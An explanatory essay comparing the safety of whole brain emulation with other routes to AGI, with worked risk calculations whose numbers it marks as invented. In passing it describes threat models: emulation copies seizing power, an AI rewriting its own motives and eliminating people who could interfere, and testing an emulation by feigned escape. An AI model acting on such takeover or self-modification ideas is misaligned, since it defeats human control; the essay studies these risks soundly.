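# The relative safety of brain emulation as a route to artificial general intelligence

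## Brain emulation and the claim that it need only be safer than the alternatives

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in enough detail to recover how its cells connect and behave, then build and run a computer model that should think and act much as that person would. The running model is also called an emulation. Nobody has done this for a human, or fully for any animal. People who work on AI safety are interested in it because an emulated person would be a machine with general, human-level intelligence, and possibly a less dangerous one than the machines that AI companies are now building. On one version of the argument, emulation need only be safer than whatever would otherwise happen.

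### Scan, model, run

Present scanning methods work on dead tissue. Technicians cut the brain into slices less than 100 nanometres thick, image each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from one slice to the next, using software and extensive human checking. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways brain research might make AI safer, the images have to resolve details about 20 to 30 nanometres across.

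The second step is to turn the wiring map into a model that can run on a computer. Modellers represent each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the cell recovers after firing or how strong a given connection is. They set these numbers by fitting the equations to recordings from living neurons. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, attributes the lack of good models even of worms and flies to the shortage of such data. He says an emulation needs at least the wiring diagram, certain cells other than neurons, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity, meaning the changes in neurons and their connections by which a brain learns and remembers. No existing model of any species has all of these. The third step is to run the model with a simulated body, so that it has something to sense and to move.

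Writers on this subject use "de novo AI" to mean AI that people design or train without copying a brain, and large language models are an example. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it predicts text well, and because people wrote the text, the model also picks up a good deal of human behaviour. But its architecture differs from the brain's, and nobody has copied any one person's memories or character into it.

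Emulation also differs from brain simulation in general, and the number of simulated neurons is a poor guide to telling them apart. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model was not a copy of that author's brain or anyone else's, and the scan could not have captured what the author remembers or cares about.

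A working emulation would count, almost by definition, as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. People can learn most kinds of intellectual work, so a faithful model of a person could too. Mineault and colleagues describe emulation as a brute-force path to AGI because its builders would not need a theory of how intelligence works.

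### Why an emulation might be the safer machine

Much of the worry about AGI of any kind comes from its being software. In a 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon gave four ways this could lead to very fast change. Once one AGI exists, its owners could copy it onto every suitable computer they have, perhaps billions of times. They could make it think faster by moving it to faster hardware. Many copies of a single mind would have less trouble coordinating than people do. And an AGI that is good at AI research could improve itself. These changes might be welcome if the AGI wanted what people want, but the range of possible goals is enormous. The more intelligent a mind is, the more deeply it can rearrange the world to suit its goals, and Salamon thought that most ways of changing the world on that scale would kill us.

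An emulation avoids little of this. It is also software, so its owners could copy it, speed it up and set a thousand instances of one person to work together. Salamon expected self-improvement to be awkward at first, because a brain resembles tangled code that wasn't designed to be modified, though experimenters could still try variations and copy whichever worked. The hope that emulation would be safer therefore has to rest mostly on its goals, how well people could understand it, and how it arrives.

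In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons for thinking emulation a safer path to AGI. Mineault and colleagues summarise these reasons and answer each in one sentence.

One reason an emulation might be safer than a trained AI is familiarity. People have long experience of other people, so they could reason about an emulation with the same empathy and guesswork, and it could reason about them in the same way. Mineault and colleagues object that this may fail for a mind running at many times human speed. The objection is fair, but a trained AI can also run fast, and people lack this familiarity with it at any speed.

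Bostrom's second reason is that an emulation should have human motives and values because it is derived from a human. But human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. A person who behaves tolerably among equals might not do so as a million fast copies, and there is little experience on which to base a prediction.

His third reason is that outsiders should be able to see emulation coming and prepare, because it needs heavy investment in scanners and recording equipment, whereas a scientific insight could suddenly accelerate some other route. Mineault and colleagues suggest, however, that early, coarse simulations might help build the next generation, and that the change could then be quicker than anyone had forecast.

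Bostrom had already hedged all three points in his chapter. Katja Grace's reading guide to it, *Superintelligence 27*, lists the caveats: experience with ordinary people is a weaker guide to modified emulations, designers might build other kinds of AI to be understandable from the start, and it is not clear why emulation would bring a slower change. The most awkward caveat is that reproducing a person's values might take a more accurate copy than reproducing the ability to do useful work. The first emulations that companies find worth running could then be capable workers with damaged or missing scruples.

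### The relative reply

Mineault and colleagues leave the three reasons undefended and reply that simulations need only be *relatively* safer than the other paths to AGI to improve on the status quo. By this relative standard, a route to AGI can be worth favouring even if it is dangerous, provided it is safer than what would otherwise happen.

If emulation need only be safer than the alternatives, a critic who points out that emulated people might seek power must also ask whether the AI that companies would otherwise build is less likely to seek it. This argument works well against the worry about fast minds, since fast thinking is a danger on every route. It is weaker against the worry about a sudden transition, because whether coarse simulations would speed up the development of their own successors is an engineering question that the comparison does not answer. The argument also includes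 no evidence that emulation is in fact safer than the alternatives.

Mineault and colleagues here cite *Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, which does not supply that evidence either. *Differential technology development* is a general paper on innovation policy. It proposes that governments and funders should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, holding back those that raise a risk and advancing those that reduce it, including safer substitutes. Its leading example is low-emission energy. The abstract names synthetic biology and artificial intelligence as promising fields for the approach and does not mention brain emulation. The citation therefore supports the principle but does not establish whether it applies to emulation.

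Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote that paper and wrote a technical roadmap for emulation with Bostrom in 2008, explains the reasoning behind the principle in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. He begins with Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can give. If that is even roughly right, a ban mostly delays a technology, and it becomes important to influence the order in which technologies arrive. A substitute technology brings the same benefits as a risky one with less of the risk. Solar power, for example, can be worth subsidising even if it does some harm, as long as it does less than the fossil fuel it displaces. Emulation would be a substitute if it did what people want AGI for with less danger, and if it arrived before the more dangerous kind of AGI or instead of it.

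Sandberg also says the approach tends to work when the safer technology has mainly direct effects, which people can judge in advance, and when money can speed up its development. He expects worse results with general-purpose technologies and with those whose effects are very indirect. Emulation looks like a hard case by these criteria, because it is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, and one of the main worries about it is what emulated researchers would go on to invent.

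### Salamon's question

The argument about emulation in particular is older than any of these works. Salamon's talk, an early and unusually careful statement of it, came three years before *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) released the video, slides and transcript in January 2014, but AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists the talk for 4 August 2011, in a workshop on the future of AGI. Google hosted the conference in Mountain View, California. Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman, her colleague at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

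Salamon began from the claim that business as usual cannot last and will eventually give way to one of four stable conditions: human extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion (runaway improvement of AI by AI) that is either controlled or uncontrolled. She argued that a world with emulations would also be temporary, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. She then asked whether going through an emulation stage improves the odds of a good outcome: "Is our shot better or worse with Whole Brain Emulation?"

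She thought it was "probably better" for emulation to come first. Emulations would be relatively well understood, so people could prepare much of the safety infrastructure before the technology arrived, and a leading project with a few years' lead might use fast emulations to do thousands of years of thinking in that time. She was less sure that anyone could make emulation come first. It needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also help people who want to build brain-inspired AI, which borrows the brain's algorithms without copying any person. She concluded only that speeding up emulation was worth investigating.

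Salamon's comparison is more demanding than the one in Mineault and colleagues' reply, which compares the safety of emulation with that of other kinds of AGI. An emulation could be safer than other AGI and still make a bad outcome more likely, if it hastened a dangerous successor or if the research behind it mainly benefited someone else's project. Salamon's comparison includes those effects, and a funder would need it to decide whether to pay for emulation research.

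The belief that emulation was comparatively safe was already common in Salamon's circle. Her abstract for the talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, mentions an informal poll of workshop participants at the Singularity Summit in 2009, the vast majority of whom thought that emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. She gives no figures, and people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample, so the poll is mainly evidence of what enthusiasts believed. A post to the Extropy mailing list in June 2011, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, argues more bluntly for the same view. Its author wrote that a future of emulations might not be nice, but that police and markets could restrain emulations, though not a single super-AGI, and that humanity has practice in making societies "out of unfriendly humans". The author conceded that huge numbers of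 copies of one individual might act together as a clan, which is a large exception because emulations would be so easy to copy.

### The revival of interest from 2023

A small group of people remained interested in the question over the next decade. In 2019 Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, held a workshop on it called *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. The workshop included interviews with Sandberg, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations concerned with existential risk.

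The pace of AI progress revived interest in brain emulation. On 22 and 23 May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire for a workshop that Sandberg chaired with Allison Duettmann, the institute's president. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report on the meeting, says that earlier discussions had generally assumed emulation was a long way off, while the arrival date of AGI was very uncertain. A fear that the neuroscience would advance AGI without making it safer also remained unresolved. Then many people moved their AGI forecasts earlier, and some began to ask whether a concerted push could bring emulation forward enough to matter.

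The organisers named three conditions for such a strategy: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the speed-up must not create new risks or ethical problems. They largely assumed that emulations would be safe, describing them as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", which is Bostrom's second reason without the caveats. Their doubts were mostly about time. Shorter AGI forecasts make a safer substitute more desirable but leave fewer years to produce one, a problem Sandberg referred to in the title of his talk, *Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?* A separate workshop on neurotechnology in January 2023 had run into the same difficulty, rating emulation as potentially the most useful of the brain-based approaches to AI safety and the least feasible.

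In Oxfordshire, participants voted for the most promising projects, and the three winners received small awards of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The top award went towards a survey of methods for imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins.

Schons first heard people discuss emulation seriously that same year, and took it up mainly as a way to limit the harm from advanced AI. After a year of research and a 175-page report, he is more hopeful about the technology and thinks a human emulation is plausible within a few decades. He is now less certain about the safety argument that drew him in, because AI is moving so fast.

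## The relative claim written as a calculation

The argument that emulation need only be relatively safer conflates three claims. The first is that an emulated person would be less dangerous than another AI of similar ability. The second is that the world would be safer if the first AGI were an emulation. The third is that funding emulation research now makes the world safer. Only the third implies what a donor or a government should do, and it is the hardest to establish.

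### From a safer machine to a safer project

Even if an emulation is safer than other kinds of AGI, a world in which it comes first could still turn out worse. Its owners might use a million loyal copies to seize power, or emulated researchers might soon design something far more dangerous than themselves. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts the later transition from emulations to a more powerful AI as a further risk, even if people handle the arrival of emulation safely.

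Bostrom writes that even if the world would be safer with emulation first, "it still would not follow that we ought to favor progress" towards it, since work on emulation might produce brain-inspired AI instead of an emulation.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws an extreme conclusion from this gap. Its author accepts that a finished human emulation would be a more or less aligned AGI, with goals that fit human ones, and that its risks would probably be worth taking given the danger from other AI. The author still opposes the research because the benefit arrives only when the emulation works, while AI companies could use partial results long before then. On this view, a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm. Because the objection is about partial results, defending the character of emulated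 people does not answer it.

The funding claim can also be true when the other two are false or irrelevant. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* wants a connectome of the whole brain because it could help researchers find the small groups of neurons behind human drives such as compassion. If that taught people how to give de novo AI a better disposition, funding the connectome would have made the world safer even if nobody ever built an emulation.

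Salamon also treated funding as a separate question, asking which would gain more from extra research, emulation or brain-inspired AI, and by how much.

### Total risk as a weighted sum

The three claims are easier to keep apart in symbols. Let pᵢ be the chance that route i reaches AGI first, and let rᵢ be the chance of catastrophe if it does. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The total risk is then

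R = Σ pᵢrᵢ

that is, each route's risk multiplied by its chance of coming first, summed over all the routes. The chances have to add up to one, so the list also needs an entry for no AGI at all within the period under study.

The claim about the order of arrival is that r is lower for emulation than for de novo AI. The claim about the machine is one of several reasons to expect emulation's r to be low, and does not itself appear in the formula. The claim about funding is that the project lowers R, after counting any effects it has on both the p's and the r's.

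The numbers in this example are invented. The risks are 0.20 for de novo AI, 0.10 for emulation and 0.35 for brain-inspired AI. A research project raises emulation's chance of coming first by 2 percentage points and brain-inspired AI's by 3, and lowers de novo AI's by 5.

| Route | Risk if it comes first | Change in its chance of coming first | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.0100 |
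| Emulation | 0.10 | +0.02 | +0.0020 |
| Brain-inspired AI | 0.35 | +0.03 | +0.0105 |
| All routes | | 0 | +0.0025 |

Total risk rises by 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point, even though emulation is half as risky as de novo AI. Moving 2 percentage points from de novo AI to emulation lowers total risk by 0.0020, but moving 3 percentage points from de novo AI to brain-inspired AI raises it by 0.0045.

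The same risks give a break-even point for any project. If emulation gains e and brain-inspired AI gains b, de novo AI loses e + b, and the change in total risk is

0.10e + 0.35b − 0.20(e + b) = 0.15b − 0.10e

This is negative only when e is greater than 1.5b, so emulation must gain more than 1.5 points for every point that brain-inspired AI gains. The project in the table added 2 points to emulation's chance, but it needed to add more than 4.5. In general, the required ratio is the extra risk of brain-inspired AI over de novo AI, divided by the reduction in risk from emulation relative to de novo AI. The ratio does not depend on emulation's initial chance of coming first, which is very hard to know.

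The ratio assumes that the r's stay fixed, but they may not. Suppose de novo AI still has an 85% chance of coming first after the project. If the research also taught people enough to cut de novo AI's risk from 0.20 to 0.197, total risk would fall by about 0.0026, cancelling all the harm in the table. An equal rise in de novo AI's risk, say because faster progress left less time for safety work, would double that harm. As long as one route is far more likely than the others to come first, small changes in its risk can outweigh any shift in probability among the others. Mineault and colleagues apply a similar idea when they screen brain-based proposals, preferring those that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

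It is also easy to misinterpret r. In this calculation, r is the risk when the project itself changes the order of arrival, which could be quite different from the average risk across all the worlds where emulation comes first. If emulation does come first, it will probably be because something held de novo AI back, perhaps a treaty, a disaster or a long technical stall. A world with a working treaty may be safer for reasons that have little to do with emulation, and a world recovering from a disaster may be more dangerous.

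### Speeding up one technology relative to another

The general policy behind the funding claim is differential technology development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. Sandbrink and colleagues credit the concept to *Superintelligence*, but Bostrom (2002) had named and defined it twelve years earlier in *Existential Risks*. He doubted that bans could be fully enforced, and a single violation involving something like a self-replicating machine could be fatal. He most wanted to speed up technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His examples were developing vaccines before biological weapons, and defences against hostile nanotechnology before the means of attack.

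In that passage, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main possible exception was if it mattered that superintelligence came through uploading, an older name for emulation, because nanotechnology "would greatly facilitate" uploading. But in the same paper he put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of a rough ranking of the most likely ways for intelligent life to die out suddenly. As he then saw it, pushing for uploading meant hastening nanotechnology, so a project could be justified on AI risk alone but not once the risk from nanotechnology was included.

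*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a 1955 essay that raises an objection to differential development as a whole. In it, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technologies and the sciences beneath them are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the obnoxious ones, and that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps half a decade. This is a serious problem for emulation, which shares most of its inputs with brain-inspired AI. It doesn't rule the policy out, because differential development needs only a change in relative speed, and the break-even ratio shows how large that change must be. Half a decade would also be a very long head start by the standards of current AI.

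Sandbrink and colleagues say the policy requires being able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change its relative timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al 2024), the peer-reviewed successor to their working paper, renames the idea and applies it to a whole portfolio of technologies. It distinguishes safety technologies from substitutes. In the formula, a substitute changes the p's because it takes probability away from a more dangerous route, while a safety technology makes another route less dangerous and so changes that route's r.

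Advocates mostly present emulation as a substitute for de novo AI. The announcement for Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) describes a "re-ordering" of technologies, in which software minds that share human goals could reduce the danger from unaligned AGI. This argument depends on emulation arriving in time. The argument that a connectome could teach people about compassion avoids that requirement, but it needs evidence that designers of de novo AI could and would use the lesson.

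### What would otherwise happen

So far the example has assumed that emulation's extra chance comes from de novo AI, at a fixed risk of 0.20. Both assumptions depend on the baseline, which is what would happen without the extra push towards emulation.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a post on the costs and timing of emulation, finds essentially no overlap between the dates when people expect emulation and those when they expect AGI. Its author cannot see how emulations would be relevant if the present race among AI companies continued. In that case, e is close to zero, the change in risk is roughly 0.15b, and any help to brain-inspired AI only adds risk unless the research also makes de novo AI safer.

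Bostrom points out that if emulation were sure to come before AI, hurrying it would be counterproductive, because a later arrival leaves more time to work out how to control a superintelligence. Promoting emulation makes most sense when the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. *Superintelligence 27* lists this close timing among the conditions that favour promoting emulation, along with pessimism about whether humans will solve the control problem by themselves.

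Regulating the race changes the risks as well as the chances. In the table below, the risk stays at 0.10 for emulation and 0.35 for brain-inspired AI, and only the risk of de novo AI varies. The numbers are again invented.

| Risk of de novo AI | Points emulation must gain for each point brain-inspired AI gains |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.20 | more than 1.5 |
| 0.12 | more than 11.5 |
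| 0.08 | no gain is enough |

A rule that lowered only de novo AI's risk, from 0.20 to 0.12, would be very beneficial, but it would also make nearly every emulation project not worth the risk. If the rule cut all three risks in the same proportion, the ratio would stay at 1.5. The effect on the case for emulation therefore depends on whether regulators also cover the brain-based routes, and a law written for large trained models might not.

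Regulation does not necessarily lower the risk from de novo AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI, including a ceiling that slows development to limit the danger at any moment. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main version of the model, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. Less productive research makes the slowdown longer, and a lower monthly risk can add up to a higher total risk over many more months. This result comes from one model with one set of assumptions, but it shows that "a regulated race" can refer to baselines with different levels of risk.

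Under a moratorium, the alternative to emulation may be no AGI. Suppose a ban holds back de novo AI and brain-inspired AI but exempts emulation, and the risk of catastrophe from other causes over the same period is 0.05. Each percentage point of probability that moves from no AGI to emulation then adds 0.0005 to total risk, even though emulation is still half as risky as the banned AI. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* makes the same point without numbers, noting that emulation is itself a form of transformative AI, so research on it brings transformative AI closer.

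Waiting has drawbacks, however. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year of delay would probably still reduce total risk, since AI is likely the most dangerous single step ahead. A delay of centuries probably would not reduce it, because alignment research should bring diminishing returns and each year brings some chance that people create another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. People also die during a delay, and *Superintelligence 27* notes that anyone who gives special weight to those now alive has a reason to want advanced technology sooner.

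Speeding up emulation research is most likely to matter under a shaky moratorium. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* supposes that emulation takes T months to build and that the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Emulation arrives in time under a solid moratorium and too late under a very weak one, whether or not the research is sped up. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those Δ months, and the chance of that is about hΔe^(−hT). This chance is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. By the paper's guess, $100 million spent before AGI might save 0.3 months of a 12-month build, which gives a chance of about 0.9% at best.

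People who seem to disagree about emulation may actually disagree about the baseline, and could give different advice even if they agreed on every fact about neurons. In the comments on the net-harmful post, the advocate of connectomics suggests that the crux may be whether the plan is to delay AGI as long as possible or to solve alignment before it comes. The post's author thinks treaties, professional norms and stigma could delay AGI significantly, and so objects to almost anything that brings it closer. The advocate thinks an indefinite delay would require shutting down basic AI research worldwide, and will accept a small speed-up in exchange for a large gain in understanding.

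### Which harms to count

Minimising R is close to Maxipok, a rule of thumb that Bostrom proposed in 2002: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule leaves a good deal open, including what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition covers outcomes that annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Emulations would presumably count as such life, so if they flourished while biological humanity died out, the outcome might not be a disaster under his definition, although it would be a catastrophe if we were counting human extinctions.

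Whether to count a seizure of power by one group as part of the risk is also a choice. If a government used AI to rule forever, some kind of human would still be in control. Salamon listed totalitarianism among the permanent outcomes, and worried that a clan of copies of one upload could take over through economic competition or hacking. She also noted that an owner could keep restoring a saved copy of an upload to stop its goals from changing. Suppose that counting such takeovers adds 0.15 to the risk of emulation and 0.03 to that of de novo AI. The totals become 0.25 and 0.23, and emulation is no longer the safer route. I made up these figures to show that the ranking can reverse. An obedient de novo AI might serve a would-be dictator just as well as an emulation would.

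Competition could also cause a slower kind of loss, with no one obviously to blame. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes uploads and other machine minds multiplying almost instantly and competing for resources, until those who spend time on unproductive activities lose out to those who don't. If people value those activities, a great deal could be lost without extinction or a coup.

What people might do to the emulations also matters. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a brain-based machine called Emma. After a series of AI disasters in the 2030s, governments ban systems more advanced than the leading model of 2030. The ban does not cover emulation, which by 2080 has become the most promising path to AGI. A company builds Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. She is therefore a composite rather than a copy of one person, but the safety testing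 would be much the same for a copy.

The company tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her. It induces fear and anxiety whenever she has an unwelcome thought, until she stops having it. This phase alone takes about 10 million subjective years, in just under two calendar years. Bradley and Saad, who do not offer the story as a forecast, find ten distinct ways the process plausibly wrongs her. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems.

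This bears directly on emulation's r. Salamon thought emulation was safer partly because researchers could test a person, restart them from the beginning and test them again, then place them in tightly controlled roles. She compared the arrangement to a panopticon and allowed that moral objections might rule it out. An estimate that uses the low risk from this regime is incomplete if it leaves out the harm to the people inside it.

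One can include harm to the machines themselves by giving each route a second number, mᵢ, which is the expected harm to them as a fraction of the badness of a catastrophe. The quantity to minimise becomes Σ pᵢ(rᵢ + mᵢ). With the original risks of 0.10 and 0.20, emulation loses its advantage over de novo AI if its m is higher by 0.10. It is unclear how anyone would settle on such a figure. De novo AI needs its own m too, because Bradley and Saad also apply their argument to near-term successors of today's language models. There is a stronger case that an accurate copy of a human brain can suffer than that a language model can, but there could be far more language models.

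Some of the harm would come well before any route reaches AGI. Researchers expect to emulate worms, flies and mice before humans. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of these emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy. If a virtual mouse can be in pain, that pain counts against the project even if de novo AI comes first and nobody ever emulates a person.

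## The routes with which emulation is compared

Summing over routes requires a list of them. The invented examples used the three routes that writers distinguished in the 2010s (de novo AI, brain-inspired AI and emulation). That list is now incomplete, and de novo AI has turned out rather differently from how those writers pictured it.

### De novo and brain-inspired AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the three routes. De novo AI has two main inputs, computer hardware and AI research, which programmers use to devise algorithms that produce intelligence. Such a machine would not care about people unless its designers made it do so. They would have to learn how to give a machine goals reliably and how to specify values such as fairness or happiness in a form it could use. Eth thinks this looks extremely difficult.

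Bostrom (2014) was more hopeful about one version of this route. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* describes a mathematical approach in which people work out intelligence from first principles, with little or no help from biology. Bostrom compares it to an exam, where a student who works out the answers probably understands more than one who copies a classmate's. The system's safety would rest on its builders' understanding of it, and ideally they could prove theorems about how it would behave as it grew more intelligent.

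In brain-inspired AI, researchers study the brain, take whatever principles seem to matter, and fill the gaps with their own algorithms. The main inputs are hardware and neuroscience. According to Eth, this route needs more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, but less knowledge of the details. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*, a short reference entry, ranks it as less safe than either of the other routes because it lacks both emulation's accurate copy of human values and the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow.

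*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts about this route, helps explain how the values could go missing. It describes the brain as a combination of large-scale learning algorithms, in the cortex for example, and specific evolved reflexes in areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Innate drives act as a reward function, marking pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. An engineer who understood the learning algorithms could give them a completely different reward function. The third post, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, gives the example of an innate drive to predict stock prices correctly. Its author expects brain-like AGI to have radically non-human and dangerous motivations unless people work to prevent it. For this route to be safe, its builders would have to copy the right drives as well as the intelligence. *Notes on technical alignment via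 human-like social drives* discusses how programmers might transplant such drives into an AGI's code.

Eth places the simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation. Emma, Bradley and Saad's composite, would belong there too.

### Eth's J-curve

Eth thinks emulation is probably the safest of the three routes and brain-inspired AI the least safe. Like Bostrom, he expects an emulation to have human values. He also expects it to tolerate small errors, because brains are resilient to small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies. Eth also argues that an unsafe emulation would be less dire than an unsafe de novo AI, because the world already has seven billion human-level minds and none has taken over. This last argument is weak because an emulation, unlike those people, could make a million copies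 of itself.

He sums up the comparison in a graph of expected safety against likeness to the human brain, which combines two effects. The first is a straight line sloping down, because more brain-like designs are messier and so harder to align with any chosen set of values. The second is a curve that rises at the right-hand side, because a machine that is very like a human brain has human values built in. Adding them gives a J shape, in which safety starts fairly high for de novo AI, falls for brain-inspired AI, and is highest for emulation.

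Eth gives no formula, but a simple one shows what the argument depends on. Let x be likeness to the brain, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect copy. Let a be the safety that designers can achieve with no likeness at all, and b the safety of a perfect copy. Then

S(x) = a(1 − x) + bxⁿ

where a larger n means that human values appear only when the copy is very close. If b is greater than a, safety first falls and then recovers, returning to its starting level at

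x = (a/b)^(1/(n−1))

Suppose a is 1, b is 1.5 and n is 6. Safety is lowest at a likeness of about 0.64, where it is less than half that of de novo AI, and it doesn't return to the level of de novo AI until likeness reaches 0.92. An emulation project that stalled at 0.8 would therefore produce something more dangerous than de novo AI. If n is 2 instead, safety returns to that level at 0.67, so the same project would produce something safer. If b is less than a, even a perfect copy is less safe than de novo AI.

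These numbers are invented, and Eth drew his curve from argument, not data. Nobody has built an AGI of any of the three kinds and measured its safety. The argument for a dip is reasonable, but nobody knows how deep or wide the dip is. Eth's point about resilience suggests that safety might level off close to a perfect copy, so that the last few errors matter little.

The curve also treats likeness as a single quantity. A machine with the brain's learning algorithms and a reward for predicting stock prices could be as brain-like overall as one with human drives and an unfamiliar way of learning, but there is no reason to expect the two to be equally safe. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a proposal by Sarma and Hay to start from values that all mammals share, because these rest on shared neural circuitry. Machine learning would then fill in the details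 from observations of human behaviour. An AI built this way might resemble a brain very little and still have some of the values that Eth places at the far right of his graph.

The dip in Eth's curve resembles the objection to half-finished projects in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, but that objection concerns the progress of a research programme rather than the resulting machine. A programme could be half finished without anyone having built a half-human AGI.

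### Bostrom's ranking and the case for human-like designs

Bostrom also puts brain-inspired AI last. Eth reports that in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom is at first ambivalent about whether emulation or de novo AI is safer, and later implies a preference for de novo AI because an emulation-first world would still face a later transition. In his article, Bostrom adds a brute-force route that relies on enormous computing power, such as a genetic algorithm that varies programs at random and keeps the ones that score best. He thinks this route, like brain-inspired AI, is undesirable because it could succeed without anyone fully understanding the result. He expects a cruder form of emulation to come first and yield a "distorted human-ish mind". He finds enhancing human cognition first perhaps the most attractive path.

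Everitt and colleagues report that Jilk and colleagues (2017) take the opposing view, preferring brain-inspired designs to other architectures. People know a great deal about human drives, and Jilk and colleagues would use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already warned that even an exact copy of a person might behave less morally than the original, and that a looser imitation might not have the human safeguards at all. Jilk and colleagues answer that proving properties of any type of AGI will probably be hard. If so, de novo AI loses much of the advantage for which Bostrom ranked it higher.

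In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, the same group (Herd, Read and colleagues) tried to show why human-like motives might be safer. They start from the usual proposal to write a fixed goal into an AI's code. As the AI continues to learn, its interpretation of that goal can change. A machine told to make people happy might start with conventional methods and later conclude that forcibly giving them heroin works better. People have some protection against this, because things they associate with a goal come to matter to them in their own right. A Christian who helps the poor for religious reasons may lose the faith and keep helping.

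But flexible motives bring a different danger. An AI that learns from rewards and can edit itself has a reason to rewrite its motives to make them easy to satisfy. It might then eliminate people because they could interfere. Herd and colleagues think this is preventable in principle but perhaps too difficult to prevent in practice.

A co-author of the 2017 paper has since given up its optimism. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* and the discussion below it, this author still endorses much of the paper's logic but expects a human-like AGI probably won't have human social instincts, since these are hard to reverse-engineer. People also behave well partly because of the society around them, and an AGI would not be in the same position. This is a serious problem for the case from familiarity, because knowing about human drives helps to predict a machine only if the machine has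 them. Brain-inspired AI is the route on which builders could most easily leave them out.

### Where large language models fit

Large language models count as de novo AI. *Position Paper* (2025), which argues that people should judge AGI safety by what they know of animals and humans, describes the models' paradigm as computational and statistical rather than biological. But the models also fit parts of Bostrom's description of brain-inspired AI. He says people already know, among other things, that the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement and has a hierarchical structure. Large language models are layered artificial neural networks, and their developers use reinforcement learning to train them. They also partly resemble the brute-force route, since developers use huge amounts of computing power to produce a system whose inner workings they only partly understand.

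So the de novo AI that companies actually build has the same fault that Bostrom held against its rivals. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives some idea of what its safety depends on instead. It sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about improving human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This method becomes harder to use as models produce work that people cannot easily judge. Another 24% was about interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand. Only two papers, or 3%, were about systems that are safe by design, for instance through formal proofs.

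The count leaves out unpublished work, and companies may have changed their priorities since 2024. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with the view that de novo AI is the route whose builders can prove theorems about it. In the formula for the J-curve, a is then lower than the older writers assumed. Cutting a from 1 to 0.3, with b at 1.5 and n at 6, lowers the break-even likeness from 0.92 to 0.72. Emulation then has an easier standard to beat, although brain-inspired AI has become no safer.

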